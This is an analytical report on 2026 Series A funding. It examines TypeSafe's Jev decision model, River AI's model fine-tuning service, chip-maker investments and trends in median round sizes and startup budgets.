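Calibration is useful because it lets a company work out which of Jev's answers a person should check. Suppose that having a person check where a complaint should go costs *h*, and dealing with one sent to the wrong team costs *L*. If Jev's answer has probability *p* of being right, acting on it without a check costs (1 − *p*) × *L* on average. This is cheaper than a check when *p* is greater than 1 − *h*/*L*. If a check costs $1 and a mistake costs $5, the threshold is 80%. The shop owner's complaint, at 86%, has an expected cost of 70 cents, so it doesn't need a check. One at 62% would cost $1.90 on average, so a person should check it.

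This works only if the percentages are accurate. Suppose Jev is 90% confident in where it sends each of 1,000 complaints. If it is calibrated, about 100 go to the wrong team, at a cost of $500, which is half of the $1,000 the company would have spent on checking. If Jev is overconfident and is right only 70% of the time, about 300 go to the wrong team, at a cost of $1,500. The company would then lose $500 compared with checking, and it couldn't tell this from Jev's answers.

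A model can also be well calibrated without being accurate. If half of all complaints are urgent, a model that answers "50%" every time is perfectly calibrated, but it can't help a buyer tell which complaints are urgent. A buyer needs a model that often gives confident answers and is rarely wrong when it does.

### Speed, cost and accuracy

In TypeSafe's own test, which is the most widely repeated, Jev was 193.6 times faster and 444.6 times cheaper than existing language models on a set of automated office tasks. 龙 reports that the company expects these figures to be at the high end of what customers will see, and that it warns the test may be biased because members of its own staff designed it.

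By TypeSafe's figures, Jev responds in 70 to 500 milliseconds, against 3 to 329 seconds for leading models on comparable questions. Its input costs $0.042 per million tokens, and its output is free. Other leading models cost between $0.20 and $10 for the same input, so Jev's input is about 5 to 240 times cheaper. A 444-fold saving must therefore include something else, most likely the output, since providers charge for every token a model writes and many models write at length before answering.

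Vercel's experience is more useful to a prospective customer, because an outside company replaced a working system. It switched from a classifier based on an OpenAI model to Jev, and 虎嗅网 reports that processing became 5 to 18 times faster and also more accurate. That is a large improvement, but at most a tenth of the headline figure. The gap probably depends on which model Jev replaced, since a company that already uses a small, quick model for sorting has less to gain than one that uses a large model built for hard reasoning. Vercel also offers Jev to its own customers, so it isn't a neutral judge, though it had no obvious reason to move its own work to a worse product.

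These results don't cover calibration, the quality TypeSafe values most, or tasks that need several steps of reasoning, which Jev isn't built for. TypeSafe calls Jev a System One model, after the psychologists' term for fast, intuitive thinking. The company advises developers to break a complicated task into small questions and combine the answers in ordinary code, but errors can accumulate when they do. If a task needs five judgments and each is right 95% of the time, all five will be right only about 77% of the time, assuming the errors are independent.

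华尔街见闻's *Codex和Claude Code都跑偏了，前OpenAI研究员称Jev出现前AI世界是个悲剧* translates a podcast interview in which Almeida said he objected to building models to do well on public leaderboards, not to testing itself. TypeSafe compares cost and ability internally, and he advises developers to measure Jev on their own work. That is sensible advice for developers, who can run the test in an afternoon, but it is less useful to outsiders trying to judge whether the company is worth $7.5 billion.

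### How much are customers paying?

When TypeSafe announced the round, it said that a third of the Fortune 500, or about 167 companies, "are getting their Jev on". *Jev creator TypeSafe closes $870M round at $7.5B valuation* (Deutscher, 2026) reported this as a third of them having adopted the model. TypeSafe's looser wording could cover both a bank that runs its customer service on Jev and a bank where one programmer opened an account to try it. TypeSafe declined to name any of the companies, so outsiders cannot tell how many are in each group.

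潘, in *a16z领投，AI决策模型Jev爆火数周即完成8.7亿融资，估值75亿美元*, relays further claims from Bloomberg's interview with the company that Jev passed a million users within days, was processing trillions of tokens a day by October, and was profitable after operating costs. TypeSafe wouldn't disclose its revenue, and it wasn't clear whether operating costs included salaries and the computing used to train new models, or only the cost of running Jev for customers. A company can easily make a profit after the cost of serving customers but lose money once salaries and training are included.

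At the published price of $0.042 per million tokens, a trillion tokens brings in $42,000. The table gives rough estimates of annual revenue at different daily volumes if customers paid the list price for every token.

| Tokens a day | Revenue at a yearly rate | $7.5 billion as a multiple of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion | $15 million | 489 |
| 3 trillion | $46 million | 163 |
| 5 trillion | $77 million | 98 |
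| 9 trillion | $138 million | 54 |

Even the lowest of these figures would be remarkable for a product less than a month old, and far above the $1 million that Wincek said was once enough for a Series A. But the true figure could be lower than the table suggests, because some of the use was free. In September each new account came with $5 of credit, enough for about 120 million tokens. A million accounts would have had 120 trillion free tokens, which at 3 trillion a day is 40 days of traffic, longer than Jev had been on the market. Most people who open an account use little of their credit, so paying customers probably accounted for a good part of the volume. Still, the token count doesn't prove that anyone was paying, and the claim of profitability is better evidence that some were.

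The Vercel figure is the most reliable of these, since the company could count the users itself. However, it measures interest in trying the model more than commitment to using it, because a developer on Vercel can try a new model by changing a line or two of code and drop it just as easily.

### Competition from OpenAI

On 6 October, three days before the round, OpenAI released a competing product called Decisions API. It runs on GPT-6 Luna, a model OpenAI already offered. This is a bad sign for TypeSafe's price, because if a rival can turn an existing model into a similar product within three weeks of Jev's launch, the product's form gives TypeSafe little protection. By 11 October, Goldstuck (2026), in *Signpost*, was describing decision engines as a new software category that the giants of AI had already entered.

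TypeSafe then has to compete by doing the job better or more cheaply. It trained Jev specifically to make decisions, using data it generated itself, and a specialized model can be smaller and so cheaper to run. But even with $870 million, TypeSafe can't sell at a loss for as long as OpenAI, which already has contracts with many of the same large companies. Other developers are cutting prices too, and Chinese labs offer capable models that anyone can download and run.

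Low prices also make it hard for TypeSafe to earn enough revenue to justify its $7.5 billion valuation. For that valuation to equal 20 times revenue, the company would need $375 million a year, which means selling about 24 trillion tokens a day at the list price. If competition halved the price, it would have to sell 49 trillion a day. An investor hoping for ten times its money would need TypeSafe to be worth at least $75 billion.

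Almeida's answer to this is that he expects cheaper machine judgment to create new demand. The model is named after William Stanley Jevons, a nineteenth-century economist who observed that more efficient steam engines led Britain to burn more coal, because people found so many new uses for cheaper power. Almeida points to company records that are too expensive to analyze now, and to programs that could check every action of another AI model before it takes effect. Because these uses would be new, they wouldn't depend on taking business from OpenAI.

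Jevons's argument is about total use, though, and higher use doesn't guarantee a seller more revenue. If the price of a decision falls by 99%, customers have to buy more than a hundred times as many before their total spending rises. That may well happen when software requests the decisions, since it can do so millions of times a day. But the money will go to whichever company supplies the decisions, and the growth Almeida predicts would also attract more suppliers.

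Casado's case relies more on demand from developers. He told Bloomberg that many of them had been trying to build something like Jev themselves and doing it badly. He compared TypeSafe to Cursor, the coding tool that his firm's partners also used as their model for Mirendil. Andreessen Horowitz invested in Cursor early, and SpaceX bought it in 2026 for $60 billion. Cursor shows that a startup can become very valuable while the leading labs sell rival products. But the firm profited from Cursor and chose it as an example after it had become one of the decade's most successful software investments, so it is little evidence of how often such investments succeed.

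The work of switching to a rival could slightly help TypeSafe keep customers. A company that has tuned its thresholds to Jev's percentages would have to test them again, because 80% from one model may not mean the same as 80% from another. For much the same reason, Almeida has promised not to alter a released version without notice. But a careful team could repeat the tests in days, and might be willing to do so for a lower price.

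### More than a deck

TypeSafe is a poor example of a company that raised a Series A "with a deck and nothing else", because anyone could open an account and use Jev from 21 September at the latest. The product had a public price, at least one known corporate user, Vercel, and a competing product from the largest company in the field. Investors who doubted the pitch could test the model themselves, whereas Mirendil's platform required an invitation.

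Wincek's description may fit the seed round better. DCVC probably committed its money before the launch, which would mean it was backing three founders and an unreleased model. On that basis, $40 million is a lot to invest, but it is less than a twentieth of what the company raised afterwards.

Almeida's career still helped to sell the product. Much of the early coverage introduced Jev as the work of one of the people behind ChatGPT, and some of it exaggerated his role. 龙 called him a co-founder of ChatGPT, and 虎嗅网 credited him with proposing reinforcement learning from human feedback, which researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind had published in 2017, three years before he joined OpenAI. Almeida attributes the speed of the round to the launch video, which spread widely and attracted executives, developers and investors at the same time, but an unknown founder with the same model might have waited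 much longer for an audience.

TypeSafe otherwise followed the traditional order of raising a seed round, building a product, finding users and then raising a Series A. But investors did not wait to see how those users behaved. After 24 days, even businesses that signed up in the first week had not reached their second monthly bill, so TypeSafe could not yet show that customers would stay or that revenue would grow steadily.

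## River AI: $1.1 billion for a company a few months old

River AI, based in Palo Alto, California, sells a service that businesses use to adapt openly available AI models to their own work. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of Elon Musk's AI company xAI, announced River AI in June 2026 and had raised $1.1 billion by 11 August. That is the largest of the five rounds counted earlier, but it includes money from a seed round, so it's unclear how much counts as Series A funding.

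### From incorporation to $1.1 billion

Babuschkin worked at Google DeepMind and OpenAI before xAI. River was incorporated in Nevada in April, according to Stanciuc's *River AI raised $1.1bn* (2026). By mid-May, Babuschkin was in talks to raise up to $1 billion at a valuation of up to $5 billion and was putting in up to $100 million of his own money, according to Forbes' *xAI Cofounder Igor Babuschkin In Talks To Raise Up To $1 Billion* (2026). Babuschkin had not yet announced River, so these talks are closer than TypeSafe's to Wincek's founder with only a deck.

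General Catalyst, a venture firm, and AMP PBC, a public benefit corporation, led the round, according to River AI's August press release. The other investors included Y Combinator, which runs a programme for new startups; Temasek, Singapore's state-owned investment company; Nvidia; and the venture arm of Nvidia's competitor AMD. Nvidia and AMD both sell chips for training and running AI models, so River is a likely customer of two of its investors.

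River did not disclose a valuation. At $5 billion, the top of the range in May, investors would get 22% of the company for their $1.1 billion if that valuation was post-money and 18% if it was pre-money. Both are close to the median dilution of 18.7% that Carta reported.

### How a customer adapts a model

River starts from open-weight models, whose weights, or parameters, anyone can download. Such a model can do many tasks fairly well, but a company that needs only one task done may do better by training a small model further on that task than by paying for a large general one.

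River's service combines two methods. The first, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, reduces how much of the model has to change. A model keeps its weights in large tables of numbers, and LoRA leaves these alone and trains a small add-on, called an adapter. If *W* is one of the tables, with *d* rows and *k* columns, the adapted model uses

*W*′ = *W* + *BA*

where *B* has *d* rows and only *r* columns, and *A* has *r* rows and *k* columns. The number *r* is the rank. The sample code in River AI's *river-client*, the software customers install, sets it to 16. For a table of 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, full retraining would adjust 16 million numbers, while an adapter of rank 16 has 128,000, or 0.8% as many.

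The second method, reinforcement learning, determines how those numbers change. Suppose an accounting firm wants a model to read invoices and return the amount due.

1. The model reads one invoice and answers four times. The answers differ because it picks its words partly at random.
2. A program written by the firm gives each answer 1 point if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. One answer is right, so the average is 0.25.
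3. Subtracting the average leaves +0.75 for the right answer and −0.25 for each wrong one.
4. The service adjusts the adapter so that the right answer becomes more likely and the wrong ones less likely.
5. The adjusted model tries the next invoice.

This is one common version of the method, and a real run handles many invoices at once. Weights & Biases, which sells a comparable service, describes the same loop of collecting answers, scoring them and updating a LoRA adapter. The scoring program has to be right, though, because if it gives a point for any total printed on the invoice, the model may learn to return the figure before tax.

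A firm that already has thousands of invoices labeled with the correct amounts can skip the scoring and train the model to predict those amounts directly. Reinforcement learning is more useful when checking an answer is easier than writing one, as with computer code.

The customer ends up with a saved version of the adapted model. River AI charges for the tokens used in training and running it, plus a monthly storage fee. The company promises customers that they will own their AI, but in practice that depends on whether they can move the adapter to another provider. River's listing on Amazon's software marketplace mentions saving models for later use or further training, but not exporting them.

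A competitor, Prime Intellect, provides some evidence that the approach works. According to Intel Capital, the venture arm of another chip maker, the finance software company Ramp used Prime Intellect's platform to train a 35-billion-parameter model to find answers in spreadsheets. The model was more accurate at this than Anthropic's Opus, and 27% faster and much cheaper than Haiku, Anthropic's small model. Intel Capital is promoting a company it invested in, and the task is narrow, but River also wants to sell models for narrow tasks.

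### Personal AI is still a plan

River's stated mission is personal AI, a model that belongs to one person and keeps learning from them. In General Catalyst's *Own Your AI Experience* (2026), an interview by the chief executive of the firm, which is River's lead investor, Babuschkin gave the example of a user who tells the model to speak more casually. A chatbot can follow that instruction by saving it as a note. River wants the model to change its weights in response, which Babuschkin called "not really possible today", though he thinks the right research could achieve it. He said the current service requires a lot of data and the ability to code, so River is concentrating on businesses for now.

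The company also has expensive plans to train its own models and make hardware. It wants to give the models' weights away and earn money from the tools for customizing them. SiliconANGLE's *Personalized AI startup River AI raises $1.1B* (2026) cites a job posting for work on a custom chip that would run customers' models. These plans help explain the size of the round, since a service that adapts other developers' models on rented computers would not obviously need $1.1 billion.

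### What $100 million of annualized revenue means

River claimed annualized revenue of $100 million five months after launch and aimed to pass $200 million by the end of the year. Annualized revenue, or run rate, is usually one recent month's sales multiplied by twelve, so $100 million means about $8.3 million in a month. If monthly sales had risen evenly from nothing, River would have taken in about $25 million over the five months. To reach $200 million, it would have to double its monthly sales to about $16.7 million.

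If the claim is accurate, businesses are already spending a lot on River's service. Mirendil had not begun charging when it announced its Series A, and TypeSafe would not disclose its revenue. But River's investors committed their money in August or earlier, so they were betting on this growth before they had seen it.

A run rate doesn't show whether sales will continue. River's customers pay for what they use and can leave at any time, so its revenue is not strictly annual recurring revenue, which comes from subscriptions or contracts. Customers' spending on training is also uneven. A customer might spend $500,000 adapting a model in one month and then $50,000 a month running it. Multiplying the first month by twelve gives a run rate of $6 million, but the customer would spend only $1.05 million over the year. The run rate also leaves out costs, which matter a great deal because River has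 to pay for computing before it can sell it.

Prime Intellect's Series A was $130 million, about an eighth of River's total, even though the company passed $100 million of annualized revenue in under a year, according to Intel Capital. Revenue therefore does not explain why River raised so much. Babuschkin's reputation and River's larger plans probably account for much of the difference.

### Is River cheaper?

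In August River advertised savings of "two to four times" compared with closed models, which customers can use only through their developers. Stanciuc noted that nobody had independently tested River's performance claims. Published prices allow a rough check of the advertised savings. The table combines River's prices on 10 November, from ModelIndex.ai's *River API Pricing* (2026), with prices from Franzen's *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models* (2026). The last column is the cost of reading a million tokens and writing a million.

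| Model | Seller | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.3 | River | $1.12 | $3.52 | $4.64 |
| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI | $2.00 | $10.00 | $12.00 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | River | $0.12 | $0.48 | $0.60 |
| GPT-6 Luna | OpenAI | $0.10 | $0.50 | $0.60 |

OpenAI's Sol costs about 2.6 times as much as River's larger model, which is within the range River advertised. River's smaller model costs the same as OpenAI's Luna. OpenAI released Sol and Luna in September for no more than half the price of their predecessors, so River's claim was easier to defend when the company made it. These prices don't include training or reflect differences in quality. A customer that can replace Sol with a small adapted model would save 95%, while one that finds Luna good enough as it is would save nothing by switching.

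River also has to compete with other companies that run the same open models. ModelIndex.ai found a lower price elsewhere for each of the four models River offered. Those lower prices matter less to customers who come for the training, but they limit what River can charge these customers afterwards if they can move their models elsewhere.

According to the press release, a business can "complete" a complex reinforcement learning run in 15 to 20 minutes. In the General Catalyst interview, however, Babuschkin said his team could "implement" one in that time with the help of a coding agent. Writing the code in 20 minutes is plausible, but the training itself could take much longer.

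### One sum, two rounds

River's press release calls the $1.1 billion "funding" and doesn't specify a series. But SiliconANGLE reported that the company had described the money as coming from two rounds, a seed and a Series A. Fenwick, the law firm that represented River, also calls it "Seed and Series A funding". These are the best sources, but AlleyWatch listed the whole sum as a Series A, and SignalBase, which tracks funding news, called all of it a seed round.

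None of them gives the split. Forbes' figures from May, $1 billion from investors and $100 million from Babuschkin, add up to the $1.1 billion announced. His money might have been some or all of the seed round, but this is a guess, and the press release doesn't mention any investment by him.

The table shows how the choice would affect Fortune's $42 billion, assuming that Crunchbase counted the full amount as a Series A.

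| Part of River's money that was Series A | US Series A total, January–October | Rise on a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| All $1.1 billion | $42.0 billion | 60% |
| $1 billion | $41.9 billion | 60% |
| Half | $41.45 billion | 58% |
| None | $40.9 billion | 56% |

The national trend therefore holds however River is counted, but River has a larger effect on smaller totals. Series A funding averaged $4.2 billion a month, so including or excluding River's $1.1 billion would change a typical month's total by about a quarter. Without River, there are four very large rounds instead of five, and their share of the total falls from 8% to 5%.

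A company in almost the same position as River AI can choose a different label for its round. Ineffable Intelligence, a London AI lab, raised $1.1 billion in April at a valuation of $5.1 billion, and AgentScout's *Weekly Funding Roundup* (2026) lists it as a seed round. Fortune's US figures would exclude the round whatever it was called, but a worldwide Series A total would be $1.1 billion higher if Ineffable had called it a Series A.

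Sail Research did something similar on a smaller scale. It runs AI models for agents that work for hours at a time, trading quick responses for lower costs. *A former Apple engineer thinks AI infrastructure is built for the wrong future* (Lazarus, 2026) reports that the company came out of stealth in June with $80 million in combined seed and Series A funding at a $450 million valuation. Kleiner Perkins led the Series A. That round was $75.5 million if the seed round matched Carta's median of $4.5 million, or $40 million if the two rounds were equal. A database that records the full $80 million as a Series A overstates that round and omits the seed round.

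Cases like Sail's could distort the figures more than cases like River's, because they attract less attention. If 50 startups each had $20 million of seed money counted as Series A funding, the total would rise by $1 billion. This would change the growth rate only if announcements combining seed and Series A rounds had become more common or larger since 2025. That is plausible, given that investors are offering some companies a second round within months of the first.

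### Why chip makers invest in their customers

Nvidia has put more venture money into AI than any other corporate investor, according to PitchBook research described in Axios' *Why Nvidia bankrolls its rivals* (2026). PitchBook's explanation is that Nvidia doesn't mind which AI company wins, as long as they all buy its chips. The Next Web's *NVIDIA tops $40bn in AI equity bets in 2026* (2026) reported that Nvidia put $17.5 billion into private companies and infrastructure funds, mostly early-stage startups, in its last fiscal year. AMD has another reason to invest, since it needs developers to build on its chips instead of Nvidia's.

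A supplier also gets its shares more cheaply than other investors do. Suppose a chip supplier invests $100 million in a startup, which spends $60 million of it on the supplier's chips. At a profit margin of 75%, roughly Nvidia's, the supplier earns $45 million on the sale, so its $100 million stake has a net cost of $55 million. It can therefore accept a higher valuation than an investor who must earn everything back from the shares.

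Critics call this circular financing. The supplier's sales look stronger because its own money paid for some of them, and the startup looks stronger because a famous company invested. If the startup fails, the supplier loses both its investment and a customer. DW's *AI ecosystem's 'circular' investment* (2026) notes that similar arrangements contributed to the dot-com crash.

Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, responded to accusations of circular dealmaking in August, when the company was helping to guarantee up to $105 billion for an OpenAI data center. In remarks quoted in Gizmodo's *Nvidia Tries to Defend Against Circular Dealmaking Accusations*, she argued that demand was strong and that if a customer failed, Nvidia could redeploy the equipment to others. Jan Frederik Slijkerman, a technology strategist at the bank ING, told DW that "genuine demand" supported the investment boom as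 a whole.

That reply depends on chips being scarce. Nvidia said in August that it would have sold more if it could have made more. In a shortage, another customer would have bought the $60 million of chips, so the supplier would have earned its $45 million anyway and the stake costs it the full $100 million. If there are more chips than buyers, the investment creates a sale that would not otherwise have happened, and the critics are right. Kress's point about redeploying equipment also holds only while other customers want the equipment.

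River is too small to matter to Nvidia's sales. Nvidia had revenue of $115.8 billion in the quarter to October, so River's entire round was less than one day's revenue. Nvidia and AMD have not disclosed how much they invested, and the press release mentions no commitment to buy chips from either. River may compete with them if it builds its own chips. The chip makers' motives could still have pushed up the price of the round, but General Catalyst, which helped lead it, is a venture firm and has to make its return from the shares.

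## The ordinary Series A in 2026

The typical Series A has grown, as have the largest ones. According to PitchBook, the median round was 39% bigger in the first half of 2026 than in 2025. AI companies probably account for much of that growth, and rounds for other startups seem to have grown much less.

### The latest medians

The *PitchBook-NVCA Venture Monitor* (Stanford, Zheng and Gao, 2026) put the median US Series A at $19.4 million in the first half of 2026, up from $14.0 million in 2025. The median pre-money valuation rose from $48.5 million to $64.0 million. Carta's median round for the second quarter was smaller, at $14.7 million.

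*VC Startup Fundraising Benchmarks From 1000 Rounds* (Walker, 2026) covers only software companies on Carta over the six months to early July and excludes top-up rounds. The median company raised $14.4 million at a valuation of $80 million and sold 18% of its shares, the lowest dilution in several years. That valuation must be post-money, since $14.4 million is 18% of $80 million.

Wilson Sonsini's *The Entrepreneurs Report* (2026) uses the law firm's own database of financings. In the second quarter, the median Series A round was $16.5 million and the median pre-money valuation was $80.0 million. The table gives post-money valuations for all four samples. Figures marked "about" are rough because they combine two medians.

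| Source and sample | Period in 2026 | Median raised | Post-money valuation | Dilution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford and colleagues, US market | January–June | $19.4 million | about $83 million | about 23% |
| Carta, all companies | April–June | $14.7 million | about $79 million | 18.7% |
| Walker, software companies on Carta | Six months to early July | $14.4 million | $80 million | 18% |
| Wilson Sonsini, its own database | April–June | $16.5 million | about $97 million | about 17% |

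The first three valuations are close together. PitchBook's median round is about a third larger than Carta's, probably because PitchBook misses more of the small rounds that companies never announce.

Fenwick's *Venture Beacon* (2026) also reports record Series A valuations in 2025, but the law firm bases the report on Carta's records, so it doesn't independently confirm Carta's figures.

Valuations rose for cheaper companies too, not only for the most expensive ones. *At early stages of VC, rising round sizes and record-breaking valuations* (Dowd, 2026) reports that the median post-money valuation on Carta was $78.7 million in the fourth quarter of 2025, 37% higher than a year earlier. The 25th percentile, the valuation that a quarter of companies fall below, also reached a record.

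The gap between the highest Series A valuations and the rest still widened. Fenwick found that the 90th percentile grew significantly in 2025 compared with the 75th percentile and below. Walker (2026) reports in *Series A liftoff* that by the second quarter of 2026, the top 5% of Series A companies on Carta had valuations above $500 million, more than six times the median.

Assuming the number of rounds was flat, if every round had grown by 39%, like PitchBook's median, total Series A funding would have risen by 39% instead of the 60% that Fortune reported. By this rough estimate, general growth accounts for about two thirds of the increase and extra growth in the largest rounds for the rest. The exact split is uncertain because the calculation mixes two databases and slightly different periods.

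Carta's own total doesn't fit well with a 60% rise. Ashley Neville, a colleague of Walker's, reported in the same newsletter on 8 July that Series A companies on Carta had raised $12.7 billion in the first half of 2026, the same as a year before. She warned that the 2026 figure was probably too low because companies were still recording second-quarter rounds, whereas they had had an extra year to record the 2025 ones. Some of the largest AI companies may also not use Carta. Even so, the gap is large, and late records may not close all of it.

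### A jump at the end of 2025

Stanford and colleagues found that the median Series A valuation had risen 89.9% since 2021, the peak of the previous boom. That implies a 2021 median of about $34 million. Round sizes have grown faster. Pilot (2026), a bookkeeping firm for startups, puts the median round in 2020 at $7.5 million, well under half the latest figure. None of these comparisons adjusts for inflation.

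The market was much weaker in 2023, when the quarterly median pre-money valuations in Wilson Sonsini's *The Entrepreneurs Report* (2025) ranged from $24.7 million to $49.5 million and averaged about $37 million. The two quarterly medians for 2026 average $65 million.

Much of the recent growth in valuations on Carta came within a few months. Carta's *Q3 2025 State of Private Markets* (2025) reported a median pre-money valuation of $49.3 million, then a record. The fourth-quarter median was $78.7 million post-money, or about $63 million pre-money, more than a quarter higher. Carta's figures for the second quarter of 2026 imply a post-money median of about $79 million, so the typical valuation barely changed over the next six months. PitchBook's large increase is consistent with this because it compares the first half of 2026 with all of 2025, including the months before the jump.

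Wilson Sonsini's figures follow a similar path but vary much more from quarter to quarter. The median pre-money valuation was $60.0 million in the third quarter of 2025, then $92.5 million, $50.0 million and $80.0 million in the next three quarters. A law firm handles a limited number of Series A rounds each quarter, so a few unusual clients can move the median, and the typical startup's value did not swing this much. The firm also revises its figures, and has lowered its median for the second quarter of 2025 from $57.9 million to $49.0 million.

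Figures for the third quarter of 2026 cover the whole venture market. Dominguez (2026), in *Global Venture Funding Hit $698B Through Q3 as Deal Count Fell 23%*, reports $515.8 billion of US deals from January to September. PitchBook counted $412.7 billion by the end of June, so if the two figures are comparable, the third quarter total was about $103 billion, half the average of the previous two quarters. This drop is weak evidence of a slowdown in ordinary Series A rounds, because the first-half total included a single $65 billion round for Anthropic.

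### AI companies and the rest

Carta's *State of Private Markets* (2026) reports first-quarter median valuations of about $300 million for foundation-model startups and $55 million for startups outside AI. If both valuations are post-money and each company sells 18.7% of its shares, the foundation-model startup raises about $56 million and the non-AI startup about $10 million.

Carta describes the first group as a small number of AI companies. They took 14.2% of all the venture money raised on its platform in the first quarter, across all stages. AI companies as a whole took more than 60%, and most of the AI money outside the first group went to applied AI companies, which build products on top of existing models.

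The ordinary AI company gets a much smaller premium. The *2025 Venture Capital Report* from the law firm Gunderson Dettmer puts the median pre-money valuation of AI companies at 1.2 to 1.5 times that of other companies. A founder selling AI software to dentists can therefore expect a valuation closer to the non-AI median than to $300 million.

AI companies cost more than others, so the overall median can rise when they make up a larger share of rounds, even if no kind of company becomes more expensive. Walker thought at least half of the software companies in his sample were probably AI companies.

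Valuation growth outside AI is harder to establish. The median for all Series A companies on Carta was $57.5 million post-money at the end of 2024. If the $55 million figure for non-AI companies in early 2026 is also post-money, it is slightly below that median. If it is pre-money, the post-money figure is about $68 million, or 18% above the 2024 median. Because the 2024 median included AI companies, the non-AI median was probably lower then. Some growth outside AI is therefore likely in either case, but much less than the overall median suggests.

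### Twenty-one companies in New York

*Series A* (2026), a monthly list from the New York technology association Tech:NYC, gives a much more extreme example. Twenty-one companies in the city raised $606.3 million in Series A rounds in April 2026, compared with 30 companies that raised $356.4 million a year earlier. The mean round therefore rose from $11.9 million to $28.9 million.

Tech:NYC itself gives higher averages, $13.7 million for 2025 and $31.9 million for 2026. Dividing $356.4 million by 26 companies and $606.3 million by 19 produces those figures, so the association probably left out four companies in 2025 and two in 2026 that had not disclosed an amount. The mean more than doubled by either method.

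With so few companies, one round can account for a large part of the change. If one of the 19 had raised $200 million, the other 18 would have averaged $22.6 million. The mix of businesses also matters. Five of the April companies worked in digital health and raised a total of $106 million, an average of $21.2 million, well below the average for the month.

The timing of announcements adds more noise to monthly totals. AlleyWatch's *The August 2026 New York Venture Capital Funding Report* (2026) counted $837.9 million raised in the city at all stages in August, with an average deal 26% larger than a year before. In September the total was $3.14 billion, almost four times as much, and AlleyWatch (2026) found that ten rounds of $100 million or more made up 69% of it. A company that announces its round in the first week of May instead of the last week of April can change the totals for both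 months.

Tech:NYC also argues that startups are raising larger rounds earlier instead of collecting several small ones first. The April 2026 companies had raised a total of $148 million before their Series A, or about $7 million each, compared with $9.6 million each for the 2025 group. That fits the argument, but the two groups contain different companies in different businesses, so the difference could easily be chance.

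### Do startups need more money?

Wincek told Chittum that a Series A of $25 million to $50 million "is not that high", although it would have been a large Series C or D when she started in venture capital. Most companies raise less. The median Series B in the first half of 2026 was $40.0 million, according to Stanford and colleagues, so her range is closer to a typical Series B than to a typical Series A.

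Wincek attributes larger rounds partly to the rising cost of staff in San Francisco and of computing power. Dowd also lists expensive AI chips and highly paid AI specialists as possible reasons. Stanford and colleagues agree that people who can build the most advanced AI are scarce and concentrated around the Bay Area. None of them gives figures for pay or rents, so their accounts support Wincek's claim that costs are rising but don't show by how much.

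Salaries are also only part of the cost of hiring. In June, Neville reported in Carta's newsletter that at AI startups between seed and Series B, the executives with modest salaries tended to have the most shares. Paying more in shares saves cash, so a startup can hire expensive people without raising a bigger round, but its founders own less of the company.

Wincek's strongest supporting figure is the rise in memory chip prices. The research firm Gartner reported in October that demand from data centers had more than doubled the price of memory in twelve months. This affects most startups only indirectly, because they rent their servers and memory is only one part of a server. If memory made up a fifth of the cost of computing, doubling its price would make computing 20% more expensive.

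Startups that pay for AI models by the token may have seen prices fall, as they did with OpenAI's Sol and Luna models. But their bills may not have fallen, because an agent that runs for hours uses far more tokens than a chatbot answering a question.

### A two-year budget

The table gives a budget for a hypothetical San Francisco company to show how much these costs matter. The company employs 20 people for 24 months after its Series A, adapts existing AI models and sells software to businesses. Every price is an assumption.

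| Cost | Assumption | Over 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | 3 at $400,000 a year | $2.40 million |
| Software engineers | 9 at $220,000 a year | $3.96 million |
| Sales, support and administration | 8 at $150,000 a year | $2.40 million |
| Payroll taxes and benefits | 20% of salaries | $1.75 million |
| Computing | $150,000 a month | $3.60 million |
| Office and equipment | $1,500 per person a month | $0.72 million |
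| Marketing, travel, legal fees and software | $60,000 a month | $1.44 million |
| Total | | $16.27 million |

The company should still have money in month 24, because raising the next round takes time. A reserve of six months' spending adds $4.1 million and brings the total to $20.3 million. But if annual recurring revenue rises evenly from $1 million to $5 million over the two years, the company takes in about $6 million from customers and needs only $14.3 million from investors.

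The budget supports a round of roughly $14 million to $20 million, close to the medians from Carta and PitchBook. Other reasonable assumptions would give a different answer, so this doesn't prove that the median company needs what it raises. The budget is more useful for seeing what would make a much larger round necessary.

| Change to the budget | Cost over 24 months, before revenue and reserve |
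|---|---|
| None | $16.3 million |
| Pay rises by 50% | $21.5 million |
| Computing costs three times as much | $23.5 million |
| The company employs 40 people | $27.5 million |
| All three | $45.2 million |

Expensive staff or expensive computing alone would bring this company to $25 million, the bottom of Wincek's range, only if it also kept a reserve. To spend close to $50 million, it would need twice as many people, much higher pay and three times the computing bill. Some AI companies have costs that high, especially if they train large models of their own, but a company selling scheduling software probably doesn't.

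Rising costs also don't easily explain how quickly the median has grown. PitchBook's median rose by 39%. For this budget to rise as much, pay would have to go up by about 60%, or the computing bill would have to nearly triple. The 20% rise in computing costs from more expensive memory would add only about 4% to the budget. Companies may also be planning to hire more people or use more computing than before, but they would then be choosing to grow faster, not paying more for the same work.

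Some founders accept more than they planned to raise and find uses for the extra money later. Sandeep Menon, who runs the marketing software company Auxia, told Dowd that investor demand led the company to raise more than it had wanted, a total of $23.5 million in seed and Series A funding. This is only one example, but it is consistent with a period when investors have a lot of money to invest.

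AI tools should lower costs. Stanford and colleagues argue that AI has made technology cheaper to build, because coding tools speed up the work and startups can build on existing models instead of training their own. According to a podcast page from Future Around & Find Out, Walker found that Series A companies have been getting smaller as AI takes over part of the work.

If the invented company could manage with 12 people (two researchers, five engineers and five others), its two-year cost would fall from $16.3 million to $11.8 million. But the AI agents that replace the other eight use computing power too. If they doubled the computing bill, the total would be $15.4 million, erasing most of the saving. A smaller team therefore leads to a much smaller round only if the agents cost much less than the people they replace and the founders raise less money instead of using the saving to build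 more.

Many companies are running low on cash despite the larger rounds. Pilot's *H1 Mid-Year 2026 VC Market Insights* (2026) found that 47% of venture-backed technology startups had less than 12 months of cash left, up from 41% in June 2024. Higher spending or difficulty raising the next round could explain this.

### Is $1 million of revenue still enough?

Wincek also claims that $1 million of annual recurring revenue (ARR) no longer secures a Series A. Another investor, in a post that Walker discussed in June, described turning down a founder with $1.5 million of ARR who expected to reach $5 million the following year. The investor said that this "isn't good enough to raise a Series A", but deleted the post after a wave of criticism.

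These are two investors' opinions, not a survey of companies that raised a round. Well-known investors see many of the most sought-after startups, so they may expect too much of an ordinary company. Walker defended the decision to pass because an investor who has already met several companies growing from $1.5 million to $5 million that year can reasonably wait for something exceptional. But he didn't accept that one investor's refusal made the company unfit for a Series A.

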